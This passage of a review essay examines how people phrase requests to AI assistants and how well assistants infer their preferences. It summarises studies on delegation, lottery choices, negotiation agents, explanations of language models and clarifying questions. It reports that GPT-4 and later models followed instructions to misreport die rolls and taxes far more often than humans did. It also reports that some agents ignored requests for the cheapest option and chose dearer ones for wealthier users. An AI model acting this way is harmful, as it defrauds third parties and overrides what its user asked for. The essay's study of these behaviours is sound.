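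People who wrote explicit rules couldn't blame vague instructions for any cheating, yet they were less honest than people who reported for themselves, which the researchers hadn't expected. Vagueness therefore isn't the only thing that encourages cheating. When delegation was optional, about half of people chose it whichever program they were offered, although the researchers had predicted that vaguer programs would attract more people.

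Most people now instruct an AI in ordinary language, so they can be as explicit or as vague as they like. When 390 people wrote instructions for the die game, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating by the writers' own account. That is close to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. The writers were not detectably more likely to ask machines to cheat than to ask humans. Independent readers classed 40% of the instructions as requests to cheat, mostly because they saw more requests for partial cheating than the writers reported. Some writers may have been hinting, or the readers may have been too suspicious.

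In a further experiment, on taxes, people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross as tax. They intended a machine to declare 82.9% of their income on their behalf and a human to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

Humans and machines differed much more when explicitly told to cheat. The researchers paid people extra for following instructions, and gave the same instructions to GPT-4. Both followed instructions to be honest over 96% of the time. When told to cheat as much as possible in the die game, humans obeyed 42% of the time and GPT-4 obeyed 93% of the time. In the tax game, humans obeyed 26% of the time and GPT-4 obeyed 61% of the time. The gap remained when humans received the instructions meant for machines and vice versa, so the wording doesn't explain it.

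GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also usually obeyed, though all of these models are now old. A general reminder that dishonesty is unfair did little to stop these three. A sentence at the end of the user's own message worked best, saying that the model was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. People who want the machine to cheat won't add that sentence themselves. A company could add it automatically, but would need to foresee each kind of cheating and write a separate prohibition for it.

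## Can people put into words what they want?

A user can know exactly how an assistant will read her request, have nothing to hide, and still write a poor one because she can't describe what she wants. If this is common, correcting people's beliefs about AI won't improve their requests much.

*Stop treating AI agents like mind readers* (Voloshin, 2026) gives a popular version of the opposite view. Voloshin writes that people explain the context to each other and check that they have been understood, but treat an AI as an oracle that already knows their business. The professionals at Google DeepMind, however, wrote twice as much for an AI as for a colleague. The article also offers no evidence that this belief is why people type commands such as "improve our marketing". A shop owner who types that may not know what better marketing would look like.

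According to *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026), users have an incomplete idea of how an AI could help them, and they often know intuitively what they want but struggle to express it. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks for advice on being more productive when the real problem is burnout. Knowing more about chatbots wouldn't by itself help that person recognize the burnout.

### Thirteen lotteries and a set of instructions

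Ellis and Huang found that people communicate their preferences better through choices than through written prompts. They ran their experiment with US adults between February and April 2026 and analysed data from 267 participants, after excluding six who had written useless instructions and 23 who had pasted in text.

Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, for instance a guaranteed payment or a chance of a larger one. The screen showed five summary figures for every lottery, including its average payment and the chance of winning the top prize. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and they could look back at their own 13 choices as they wrote. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs, and the researchers measured how many of these choices Claude Opus 4.5 could predict from different kinds of information.

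| What Claude knew about the participant | New choices it predicted (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65 |
| Choices from two easy pairs | 68 |
| Instructions the participant wrote | 71 |
| Instructions Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73 |
| All 13 choices | 74 |

Claude could predict 65% of choices without knowing anything about a participant, partly because some lotteries were plainly better than others. Seeing participants' written instructions raised accuracy by 6 points, about two-thirds of the 9-point gain from seeing their past choices. Two past choices could improve predictions as much as the instructions did, as long as they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to expose irregular preferences. A standard economic model fitted to all 13 choices predicted 75% correctly, about as well as Claude.

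The advantage of choices over instructions is modest for any one person. Claude's two sets of predictions differed on 25% of the questions, or about three of the 13. Because each question had only two options, one prediction had to be right whenever they differed, and we can work out how often it was the one based on choices:

½ × (1 + 0.034 / 0.25) ≈ 0.57

The two methods differed in accuracy by 0.034 before rounding. So when predictions based on a participant's words and past choices disagreed, the one based on past choices was correct 57% of the time.

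### Why Claude wrote better instructions

Claude wrote its instructions from the same information as the participants, so their problem wasn't a lack of facts. Participants' instructions averaged 239 characters, and Claude's averaged 1,546. Words such as "highest" and "chance" were five times more common in participants' instructions, while "expected" and "value" were seven times more common in Claude's.

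Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggled to put their preferences into words. As further evidence, they report that the two methods were closer in accuracy when a participant's instructions resembled Claude's. But this similarity explained only about 1% of the variation in the accuracy gap, so it adds little to their case.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also predicted 74% of choices from Claude's instructions, so it seems unlikely that their advantage comes just from Claude writing in a way that is easy for Claude to follow. When GPT-5.4 wrote its own instructions from the participants' choices, it predicted only 71%, no better than it did with the participants' instructions. Turning 13 choices into a useful description seems to be hard even for a capable AI.

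Some participants may also have had little reason to try. Their instructions could determine their bonus in one of four equally likely cases, or in two if they also chose to rely on those instructions. A participant who wrote as well as Claude, raising the accuracy from 71% to 73%, would have got the lottery she preferred about one percentage point more often at best (0.5 × 0.02), and few people would write six times as much for that. The gap between the two methods was smaller among participants who described themselves as more patient, which fits this explanation. It was also smaller among those more comfortable with AI.

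### Preferences that are harder to describe

Choices had the biggest advantage over instructions among people whose preferences broke a standard rule of economics. Suppose a woman prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40. According to expected utility theory, she weighs the value she places on each prize, u, by its probability, so

u(30) > 0.8 × u(40)

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

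0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(40)

She should therefore also prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $40. But many people who take the certain $30 switch to the $40 when both prizes become unlikely. The economist Maurice Allais described inconsistencies of this kind in 1953. Ellis and Huang used these probabilities in some of their lotteries, though the prizes here are invented. Each participant had four opportunities to show such a reversal. A quarter of the participants showed none, and 23% showed three or four.

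The researchers' statistical model estimates that, for participants with no reversals, Claude's accuracy is about 77% from instructions and 78% from choices, which is not a significant difference. For those with four reversals, the estimates are about 61% from instructions and 68% from choices.

Ellis and Huang suggest that irregular preferences have more parts to describe. Someone who follows the theory needs to tell the AI only how she feels about risk, and "take the safe option unless the gamble pays much more on average" conveys much of that. Someone who reverses also has to explain how she treats certainty and small chances, which requires noticing that she treats them differently. Her choices show the pattern even if she hasn't noticed it.

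The number of reversals also partly reflects carelessness, because a person choosing at random would show two of the four reversals on average. Careless people may write careless instructions too. But their past choices should also predict their new ones poorly, so carelessness doesn't easily explain why past choices kept more of their predictive value.

### Choosing whether to show or tell

After writing their instructions, participants decided whether an agent acting for them should use their past choices or those instructions. Past choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with no difference for the rest. Among people for whom one method worked better, 56% picked it, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected by chance. If everyone in this group had picked past choices, 62% would have been right (46 / (46 + 28)).

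People mostly acted on their beliefs. When the researchers later paid them to guess how well each agent had done, 82% expected the agent they had picked to do at least as well as the other. On average, those who picked instructions thought instructions worked better, but choices did. Those who picked choices were right about which was better but greatly overestimated the difference.

So the experiment found a mistaken belief about which information helps an AI. This is quite different from a belief about what the AI wants, and it may not even be mainly about the AI. A participant could overrate her instructions because she thinks Claude can infer what she leaves out, or because she thinks she writes well. She also stated her belief after making her decision, so she may have been justifying her decision.

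The 56% figure probably overstates how confused people were. Which method did better for a particular person depended on the about three questions where the predictions differed, so chance must often have determined the result, and people couldn't have predicted that.

People may also have good reasons to prefer a less profitable way of using AI. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three-player bargaining games with an AI that advised them, coached them or negotiated in their place. They preferred the adviser, although groups earned the most when their members could delegate. Some may have misjudged the AI, but others may have been willing to earn less to keep control.

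### Lotteries and flights

Each lottery consists of a few numbers and is much like the others. Most requests to an assistant are more complicated and varied, and the assistant may have no comparable choices to learn from. People also rarely have to explain their attitude to risk, so participants may have found it harder to describe than a hotel or a haircut. Unlike users in an ordinary chat, they couldn't see what Claude did with their instructions and revise them.

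In Ellis and Huang's everyday example, which resembles the Lisbon booking, an AI told to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington picks one with an extremely long layover. This isn't a very good example of a preference that is hard to express, because anyone can write "no layovers over five hours". A traveller who leaves this out may have trusted the assistant to avoid long layovers.

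Some facts are also much easier to state than to show through behavior. An assistant learns more about a peanut allergy from one sentence than from months of restaurant bookings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. One man's agent judged his taste correctly but bought him the same snowboard he already owned, because it didn't know he had one.

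An AI can also draw unwelcome conclusions from a user's personal information. Mireshghallah (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 agents access to details such as a user's emails and asked them to choose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Eight of them systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users than for others who made the same request, and some did so even when asked for the cheapest option. A user who shares personal information with an assistant may therefore have to tell it what to ignore, and some assistants won't follow that instruction.

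### What people say they like

Psychologists have long doubted that people know why they like things. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their judgements with a plausible theory of what should have mattered, so those explanations are accurate only when the theory happens to be right.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined how well people's stated priorities match what they reward in an AI's answers. In data from late 2023, 1,396 people rated the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, and then scored 29,347 responses from 21 models. People who cared more about a quality did not give higher scores to responses whose text measured higher on it, but they did favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it. People seem to have known what impression they wanted an answer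 to make, but not which features of the text would create it.

People's concrete requests predicted how much weight they gave length in their ratings, but their broad priorities did not. People who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight, even when they had asked in an earlier conversation, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. An AI can therefore learn more about a person from "keep it short" than from "be helpful", which nearly everybody wants. Participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 90 out of 100 on average.

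Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, report a sharper mismatch between what people say matters to them and what they choose. Fifty people each chose 15 times which of two emails they would rather have an AI help them write. Afterwards, they ranked urgency as the most important of four factors, but urgency did not predict their choices at all, while the effort of writing the email did. A rule based on people's stated rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 61.3% for a rule based on their behaviour.

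Participants came close to ranking effort first. On a scale where 1 was most important and 4 least, effort had an average rank of 2.18, just behind urgency at 2.06. They were badly wrong about urgency, but they knew that effort mattered, so Lai and colleagues go too far in calling the result a complete inversion of people's preferences.

### One goal, many instructions

People who want the same thing can also differ in how well they instruct an AI. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal between them was worth $4,000. Everyone wrote one set of instructions for buying and another for selling, and earned a bigger bonus if their agents won more of that $4,000. They saw examples of good and bad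 instructions and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked.

The outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other directly, even though the researchers set the goal and personal tastes should not have affected the results. Participants' characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation. Because the agents knew nothing about these characteristics, they must have affected the outcomes through the instructions, whose content explained 63% of the variation. Using better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an AI agent to pursue one's own goal "machine fluency", and they warn that it could become a new source of inequality.

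Participants in this experiment didn't have to work out what they wanted, so that difficulty can't explain why some instructions worked better than others. Some participants may have been poor negotiators, not bothered to practise, or misunderstood how an AI agent behaves. Someone who can't haggle in person may have nothing useful to tell an agent, even if she is good at using machines.

Anthropic found much less evidence that instructions matter. Its employees' agents did not sell more items, get significantly better prices or pay less when told to bargain aggressively, once the researchers accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered more. When selling the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more than the smaller Haiku 4.5, in a market where the median price was $12.

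The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Participants in the car experiment wrote an entire strategy. In Anthropic's study, Claude interviewed the employees, and their answers went into a prompt that Anthropic had set up. This setup could have evened out differences in how well people write instructions. Anthropic also looked only at whether people asked for aggression, and with 69 participants it could easily have missed a modest effect.

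A mistaken belief seems to have shaped people's instructions in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a study of an international competition between negotiating agents. According to MIT Sloan, many entrants assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, but cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse than warm ones. These entrants said clearly what they wanted but were wrong about what would work. However, entrants chose their own styles, so more skilful negotiators may have favoured warmth and done well for other reasons.

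### Telling the two explanations apart

The main result of the lottery experiment fits both explanations. If people can't describe their preferences, giving the AI their past choices supplies what the words left out. But it does the same if people could have described their preferences and saw no need, for instance because they expected the AI to choose as they would. The explanations make different predictions in other situations:

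| Situation | If a mistaken belief is to blame | If words are to blame |
|---|---|---|
| The user learns how the AI fills gaps | She writes a fuller request | Her request barely changes |
| She writes to a human who knows just as little about her | She may write more | She leaves out the same things |
| The AI sees her past choices | It serves her better | It serves her better |

The best evidence that the gap comes from difficulty putting preferences into words is that it is larger among people with irregular preferences. These people have more to describe, but there is no obvious reason they would have stranger beliefs about Claude than everyone else. GPT-5.4 also had trouble with the same writing task, which suggests that the task itself is hard.

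Beliefs are better at explaining omissions that anyone could have put into words, such as the long layover. In the Würzburg experiment on medical reports, people wrote less about a headache for a chatbot than for a doctor, so those writing for the chatbot could presumably have said more.

Both causes can also affect the same request. A requirement appears only if the user thinks it needs saying and is able to say it. If these are independent,

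P(stated) = P(thinks it needs saying) × P(can say it)

If both probabilities are 0.5, people state a quarter of their requirements. Completely correcting their beliefs would raise this to half, as would giving them all the words they lack. Doing both would raise it to 100%. Each remedy alone would fix a third of the omissions, and because the remaining third needs both, there is no single answer to how many poor requests are due to mistaken beliefs.

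People may leave requirements out of their first requests because of what they believe about the assistant or because they have trouble describing what they want. Changing only their beliefs would measure only the first effect. To measure both, researchers could have everyone ask for the same thing, such as a flat to rent, and count the requirements in each first request. They would randomly divide people into four groups. One would see accurate demonstrations of how the assistant handles missing details, another would get help describing what they want, a third would get both, and the last would get neither. The help would have to avoid hinting that the assistant needs more detail, because that would change people's beliefs too.

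The researchers would also need to know each person's actual requirements, which they could learn by having everyone choose between pairs of flats afterwards. Someone who always rejects ground-floor flats but never mentioned the floor has left out a requirement. If the demonstrations changed people's beliefs but those people still left out such requirements, while people who got help with words included them, then the mistaken belief was not what had kept people from mentioning them.

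## Does explaining the system correct mistaken beliefs?

Everyday use did not seem to teach people what GPT-4o would choose, so they may need to be told. Researchers have described AI systems to people in videos, articles, warnings and single sentences, then checked what people believed and did. A short description can change beliefs within minutes, especially if it makes an AI sound more like a person, but changing how people use the AI is much harder.

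### Telling people what a chatbot wants

Few experiments try to change what people think an AI wants. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) did so with 310 people, who each tried a chatbot for mental health support for about half an hour. The researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about its users' wellbeing, another that it had no motives, and a third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. Whatever they were told, half the people in each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half to a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows fixed rules.

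People were more likely to believe a reassuring description of a chatbot than a warning about it. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of those who read that the chatbot cared believed it, and 79% of those who read that it had no motives thought it was neutral. Only 44% of those who read that it was malicious believed that. Ruby Liu, one of the researchers, suggests that a warning mainly prompts people to form their own opinion. Participants also had some evidence against the warning, since they spent half an hour with a chatbot built to support them. The caring description can't explain all of the 88%, because some people would probably have found the chatbot caring anyway.

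In this experiment, behaviour did change along with belief. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more positively, it replied more positively, and the effect grew as the conversation went on. They also rated its mental health advice more highly. Scientific American reports that the feedback loop did not appear with ELIZA. So a belief about a language model's motives can help make itself true, and a user who expects hostility may never find out that she caused it. But the researchers measured the conversations' tone, and a warmer message doesn't necessarily describe a problem more fully.

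### Machine, tool or companion

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, tested fuller explanations. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 US adults with no expertise in computing to watch one of three videos about language models, or no video. The videos lasted under five minutes and shared a narrator, an introduction and a passage on how models learn from data. They differed in one part, modelled on Dennett's three ways of explaining a system: by its mechanism, purpose or intentions.

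*Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, an earlier paper on the experiment, quotes the video scripts. The machine video explained that language models "simply predict what word comes next". The tool video covered what the models are good for and how to use them well. The companion video compared talking to one with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". Everyone then rated, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly), how capable language models are of 40 things, such as reasoning, having intentions and getting hungry.

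Only the companion video changed these ratings. People who watched it rated cognitive abilities such as reasoning at 5.00 on average, compared with 4.47 for everyone else. They rated capacities the researchers labelled "emotional", which also included having intentions and free will, at 2.15, compared with 1.62. Ratings for bodily states such as hunger stayed close to 1. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn their own conclusions from it.

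The machine video didn't measurably lower any group of ratings. Ratings of intentions and emotions couldn't have fallen much, because most people already gave scores near the bottom of the scale. But that doesn't explain the result for cognitive abilities, where scores had plenty of room to fall.

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to a new sample of 604 people, and this time also measured behaviour. For each of eight obscure factual questions, participants read a response from a fictitious language model called Theta and then chose between two possible answers. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One said that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there was completely banned. The researchers counted how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The table shows the results alongside the average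 ratings from the first experiment.

| Video | Average rating for all 40 capacities, 2024 | Gave the same answer as Theta, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.89 | 75.8 |
| Machine | 2.80 | 75.1 |
| Tool | 2.90 | 74.4 |
| Companion | 3.37 | 76.6 |

The companion video raised the ratings again in 2025, but the people who watched it did not rely on Theta significantly more than anyone else. People who watched the machine video agreed with Theta 57% of the time when it contradicted itself, compared with 62% across all participants. When Theta was consistent, they agreed slightly more often than average (87% against 85%). They seem to have become more selective about when to agree with Theta, not just more suspicious of it.

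The companion video changed beliefs about the AI's mind but didn't change reliance. The machine video did change one kind of reliance, even though those beliefs stayed the same. If it did this by correcting a mistaken belief, it was probably one the survey didn't cover, such as the belief that a language model checks what it writes.

Being warier of contradictions wasn't enough to make people more accurate in this experiment, because half of the contradictory responses gave the right answer. If someone agrees with a proportion p of such responses, whether they are right or wrong, her accuracy is

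0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is. Outside the experiment, a contradiction is probably a better sign that something is wrong.

Using Theta also seems to have partly reversed the effect of some videos. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated language models' cognitive abilities after answering the questions gave 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated them first. The difference was similar among people who had watched the tool video. Seeing a few bad answers may therefore correct an inflated view of an AI's intelligence, at least when the AI is as unreliable as Theta.

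In the first experiment, people who watched the tool video were more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.39 out of 7, against 4.70 with no video), which makes sense because the video gave them tips. But the machine video also raised confidence, to 5.15, although its distinctive part was about how models generate text. The researchers didn't ask anyone to write a prompt, so we don't know whether the confidence was justified.

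### A lesson on how a writing assistant works

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) measured what people typed after an explanation. They recruited 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants and gave each 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Pressing Tab showed up to five suggestions for continuing the letter. People could also type guidance, for instance about tone, into an "Instruction Box". To see how carefully people checked the suggestions, the researchers had the system add a spelling or grammar mistake to two in every five.

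Before they started, half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, which the researchers hoped would give them a functional mental model. The rest watched a nine-minute version meant to give them a structural model of how the assistant worked. It also explained how a language model generates suggestions and how the system filters them, with examples of how the letter's opening and the Instruction Box affect the suggestions.

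People who watched the longer lesson did better on questions about how the assistant worked. Rismani and colleagues also expected them to request more suggestions, accept a larger share, edit them more and write more instructions, but none of these differences was significant. People in both groups said they used suggestions when they were stuck or when one sounded like something they would write, and neither reason depends on knowing how the system works.

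People who had learned how the assistant worked seemed to give more context in their instructions. One wrote "Emphasize and weave my roles in higher education, mental health, and clinician training", while a typical instruction from the other group was "highlight digital skills". This would be a good result of teaching, but the evidence is only several cases from the researchers' own reading of 315 instructions. Both groups asked for the same kinds of thing.

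People who had learned how the assistant worked wrote letters with more errors (d = 0.67) than those who had not, though the researchers judged both groups' letters about equally relevant, clear and suitable in tone. They also accepted more of the faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. They rated the assistant as somewhat easier to use, but this difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for testing several ratings. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem competent, so people trusted it too much.

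That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 10 of the 24 people who watched the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 16 of the 24 who watched the shorter one. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on how many faulty suggestions people accepted, but with so few people they could easily have missed one. An earlier trial with eight people had the opposite result. Among people who had learned how the assistant worked, 11% of the suggestions they accepted were faulty, compared with 22% among the others.

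The small sample also limits what we can conclude from the lack of differences in behaviour. With 24 people in each group, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

d ≈ 2.8 × √(2 / 24) ≈ 0.8

where 2.8 is the multiplier for an 80% chance at the usual 5% threshold. With a difference that large, a randomly chosen person from one group would write more instructions than a randomly chosen person from the other about 71% of the time. A lesson with a smaller but still useful effect would probably have looked like a failure.

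Longer teaching might do more than a nine-minute video. In the study by Rismanchian and colleagues, undergraduates who knew more about language models were better at estimating what chatbots could do, but they may also have differed from their peers in other ways. Predicting that a chatbot will fail at a task is also a different skill from writing a request that helps it succeed.

### Does it matter if people write that AI "thinks"?

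Critics of how journalists and companies write about AI often object to human terms such as "thinks", "decides" and "hallucinates", because these words could lead readers to expect too much of the technology. If the critics are right, more careful wording might prevent mistaken beliefs.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by editing real articles about language models and recommendation systems. In one version, the researchers wrote that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and in the other they referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants read seven or eight pages in one style or the other. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well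 safety tests work, and whether it is good for society. Another group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI. The analysis covered 815 people.

The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if the wording has an effect with how probable they are if it has none. When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. Reading about language models in human terms also didn't make people use more such terms when they described a chatbot themselves. An earlier experiment in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) compared trust in products described with and without human terms. According to Hou and colleagues, it also found no overall difference.

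The articles on danger had a much stronger effect. After reading them, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change). They also became less confident in safety testing (a Bayes factor of 37), although some of that shift could be because the survey asked different questions about it before and after the reading. People can therefore change their minds about AI in a single session, but an article's content seems to influence them more than its choice of verbs.

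Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, also found that what people are told about an AI affects how they react. In four experiments with 2,702 people, they described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. People were more likely to see a mind in the AI and care how others treated it if it was called sentient than if it was called autonomous, but calling it autonomous made AI seem more threatening. People also inferred one quality from the other, especially autonomy from sentience. An article that dwells on an AI's feelings might therefore lead readers to expect it to act on its own.

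None of this rules out a slow effect from years of daily reading about AI that "thinks." Hou and colleagues also didn't ask what people thought an AI wanted or how it would treat a vague instruction. The two versions could leave readers with the same opinion of AI's effect on society but still lead them to write different prompts.

### Disclaimers, reminders and removing "I"

A warning next to an AI's answer reaches people as they decide whether to trust it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three ways of discouraging misplaced trust while people used a language model to answer difficult questions. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen worked best. It helped people rely on the model when it was right and not when it was wrong, without taking significantly more time, but only on one of the two tasks, questions from the American law school admission test. Highlighting words the model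 was uncertain about, or removing its direct answer, reduced excessive trust but slowed people down and did not improve their judgement overall.

A disclaimer can work without correcting a belief. Most chatbot users have probably heard that chatbots make mistakes, and the disclaimer may simply remind them to check for errors.

Other warnings address a mistake that few people make. Some policymakers want chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human, partly to prevent unhealthy attachments. In MSUToday (2026), researchers argue that people who feel attached to a chatbot already know it isn't human, so the reminders may have no effect. The reminders could even strengthen attachment. In UWM's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo explains that people confide in chatbots because they expect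 no judgement or gossip from something that isn't human, and that confiding strengthens attachment. The researchers draw on existing studies and have not tested the reminders themselves.

If they are right, the same true belief could make requests more or less detailed. In the Würzburg experiment, people told a chatbot less about a headache than they told a doctor, but someone with an embarrassing symptom might tell the chatbot more.

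Developers can also change how an AI talks about itself. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) lists ways to make a chatbot's output less human, such as deleting phrases like "I think" and "I understand", cutting greetings and conversational remarks, and replacing "I am not allowed to discuss" with "One is not allowed to discuss". Some evidence suggests that removing expressed feelings could affect what people believe about an AI. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), people saw more consciousness in passages where an AI expressed its own emotions or reflected on itself, and less in passages that displayed knowledge. Showing empathy for the user made no clear difference.

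But people don't believe everything an AI says about itself. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes research in which an AI's explicit claim to be sentient had only a limited effect on whether people believed it, because they tended to see the claim as pretence. They might be just as suspicious of a scripted denial.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of making a chatbot's manner more or less human. In the study, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with different versions of GPT-4o. The most human version had a name, used emojis and informal language, varied its speed, and showed warmth and empathy. The least human version had a robot icon and kept to facts. People rated the most human version 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale, but not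 significantly more conscious, intelligent or competent. Whether they trusted it more varied by country.

A plainer chatbot may therefore feel less like a person without changing what people think it is. In an earlier study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 people what had made their chatbot seem human or not. Of these, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well the chatbot understood their point of view and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness or warmth. A chatbot that never says "I" but replies fluently and to the point would keep most of the qualities people noticed.

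### Is "it only predicts the next word" any better?

Correcting a mistaken belief by explaining the mechanism can create another. Suppose a woman learns from the machine video that a language model just predicts words, then asks an AI agent to delete "the old one" from a list of project files. The explanation gives her no reason to expect the agent to find something that fits the description and act on it, as the agents tested by Ji and colleagues typically did. Her neighbour thinks of the agent as an eager assistant that hates to leave a job unfinished. His theory is less scientific but predicts the agent's behaviour better, so he is more likely to name the file he wants deleted.

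Dennett's chess player likewise predicts the computer best by assuming it wants to win. Chen and colleagues found that the machine video helped people on a task where the AI only answered questions. They didn't test whether it helps people supervise an AI that can act.

The best reply is that "it predicts the next word" is an incomplete explanation, because it leaves out what makes one word more likely than another. Training on people's ratings is part of what does, and it gives users a reason to expect the model to agree with them. The model also works only from what it learned in training and the text it is given, so an assistant can't allow for a nut allergy that nobody has mentioned and that it can't look up. A user who understands this has a reason to mention the allergy, without having to imagine that the assistant wants anything.

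Even a short explanation of how the system works is enough to predict some failures well. A system that produces plausible text one word at a time can easily say that diving is allowed at Port Royal and then say that it isn't. Someone who thinks of the system as a knowledgeable friend may assume that she has misread the answer.

An accurate explanation may still not change how people use a system, as the cover letter study suggests. The assistant in that study did work by continuing the text, and the longer video explained how people's own words affected its suggestions. People learned this but used the assistant in much the same way, possibly because the video did not tell them what to do differently. Goergen and colleagues had more success with applicants who expected an AI to assess them. After writing down why an algorithm might value intuition, these applicants described themselves as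 less analytical. That exercise dealt with how the AI would treat what they wrote, so its practical consequence was obvious.

This suggests that people who want to write better requests need to know what an assistant does with an incomplete one. For the trip to Lisbon, the useful lesson would be "if you don't mention departure times, it may book the 5 a.m. flight without asking". Such lessons go out of date when the assistant's defaults change, unlike the general lesson that an assistant can't use a fact it has no way of knowing.

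## Can an interface draw out better requests without changing beliefs?

People don't have to know how an assistant fills gaps in a request if it first finds out what they want. It can ask a question, show a rough draft, look at their past choices or list its assumptions. These designs could help people who have mistaken beliefs about AI and people who struggle to describe what they want. They also require something from the user, usually attention.

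### When a question is worth asking

In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the assistant estimates how much knowing the answer to a question would improve its choice, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the user's time and effort.

Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon. The assistant finds one at 5 a.m. and another at 10 a.m. that costs £25 more. It thinks there is a 30% chance that he hates early starts so much that the 5 a.m. flight would leave him £40 worse off, even after the saving. Otherwise he would rather keep the £25. If the assistant guesses, the expected losses are

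5 a.m. flight: 0.3 × £40 = £12

10 a.m. flight: 0.7 × £25 = £17.50

The 5 a.m. flight is the better guess, but it still carries an expected loss of £12. If answering "Is 5 a.m. too early?" costs him the equivalent of £1, the assistant should ask. If the wrong choice would cost him only £2, as with a window or an aisle seat, the expected loss from guessing would be about 60p, and the assistant should pick one without asking.

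The rule works only if the assistant estimates its own uncertainty accurately. If it wrongly puts the chance that he minds at 2%, the expected loss from the 5 a.m. flight falls to 80p, so it books without asking. Dong and colleagues had the models estimate these probabilities themselves. The estimates were reasonably accurate when a model was guessing an animal but less accurate when it was diagnosing an illness, where a skipped question could do more harm.

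In their tests, the rule matched or beat the best of several simpler methods, such as asking a fixed number of questions, in 18 of 20 settings. But the researchers assumed a penalty for each question instead of measuring how much questions bother people. At the highest penalty they tried, an assistant that never asked anything did better.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tried to measure that price. They scored each question as

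cost = 1 + reading effort + avoidability

where the last two run from 0 to 1. A question is avoidable if, for instance, the user has already answered it or the agent could look the answer up. An AI model did the scoring, and two people checked the result by comparing pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Leaving out ties, they found the conversation with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time. Pointless questions seemed to tire them more than long ones did.

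The researchers then limited how many questions eight models could ask in customer service and shopping tasks, where simulated users revealed details only when asked. A limit of one question reduced the demand on users' attention by 73% but kept only 49% of the improvement that came from asking. A limit of three reduced the demand by 36% and kept 80% of the improvement. Telling models to ask sparingly reduced the demand by just 16%, and an adapted version of Dong's rule did not reduce it.

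The quality of a model's questions matters more than the number. On telephone support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9 points. In the shopping tasks, each request left out about seven requirements, and the models uncovered only 31% of them even with no limit on questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes another test in which ten models asked too little, and this got worse as the conversation went on.

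### Training an assistant to ask

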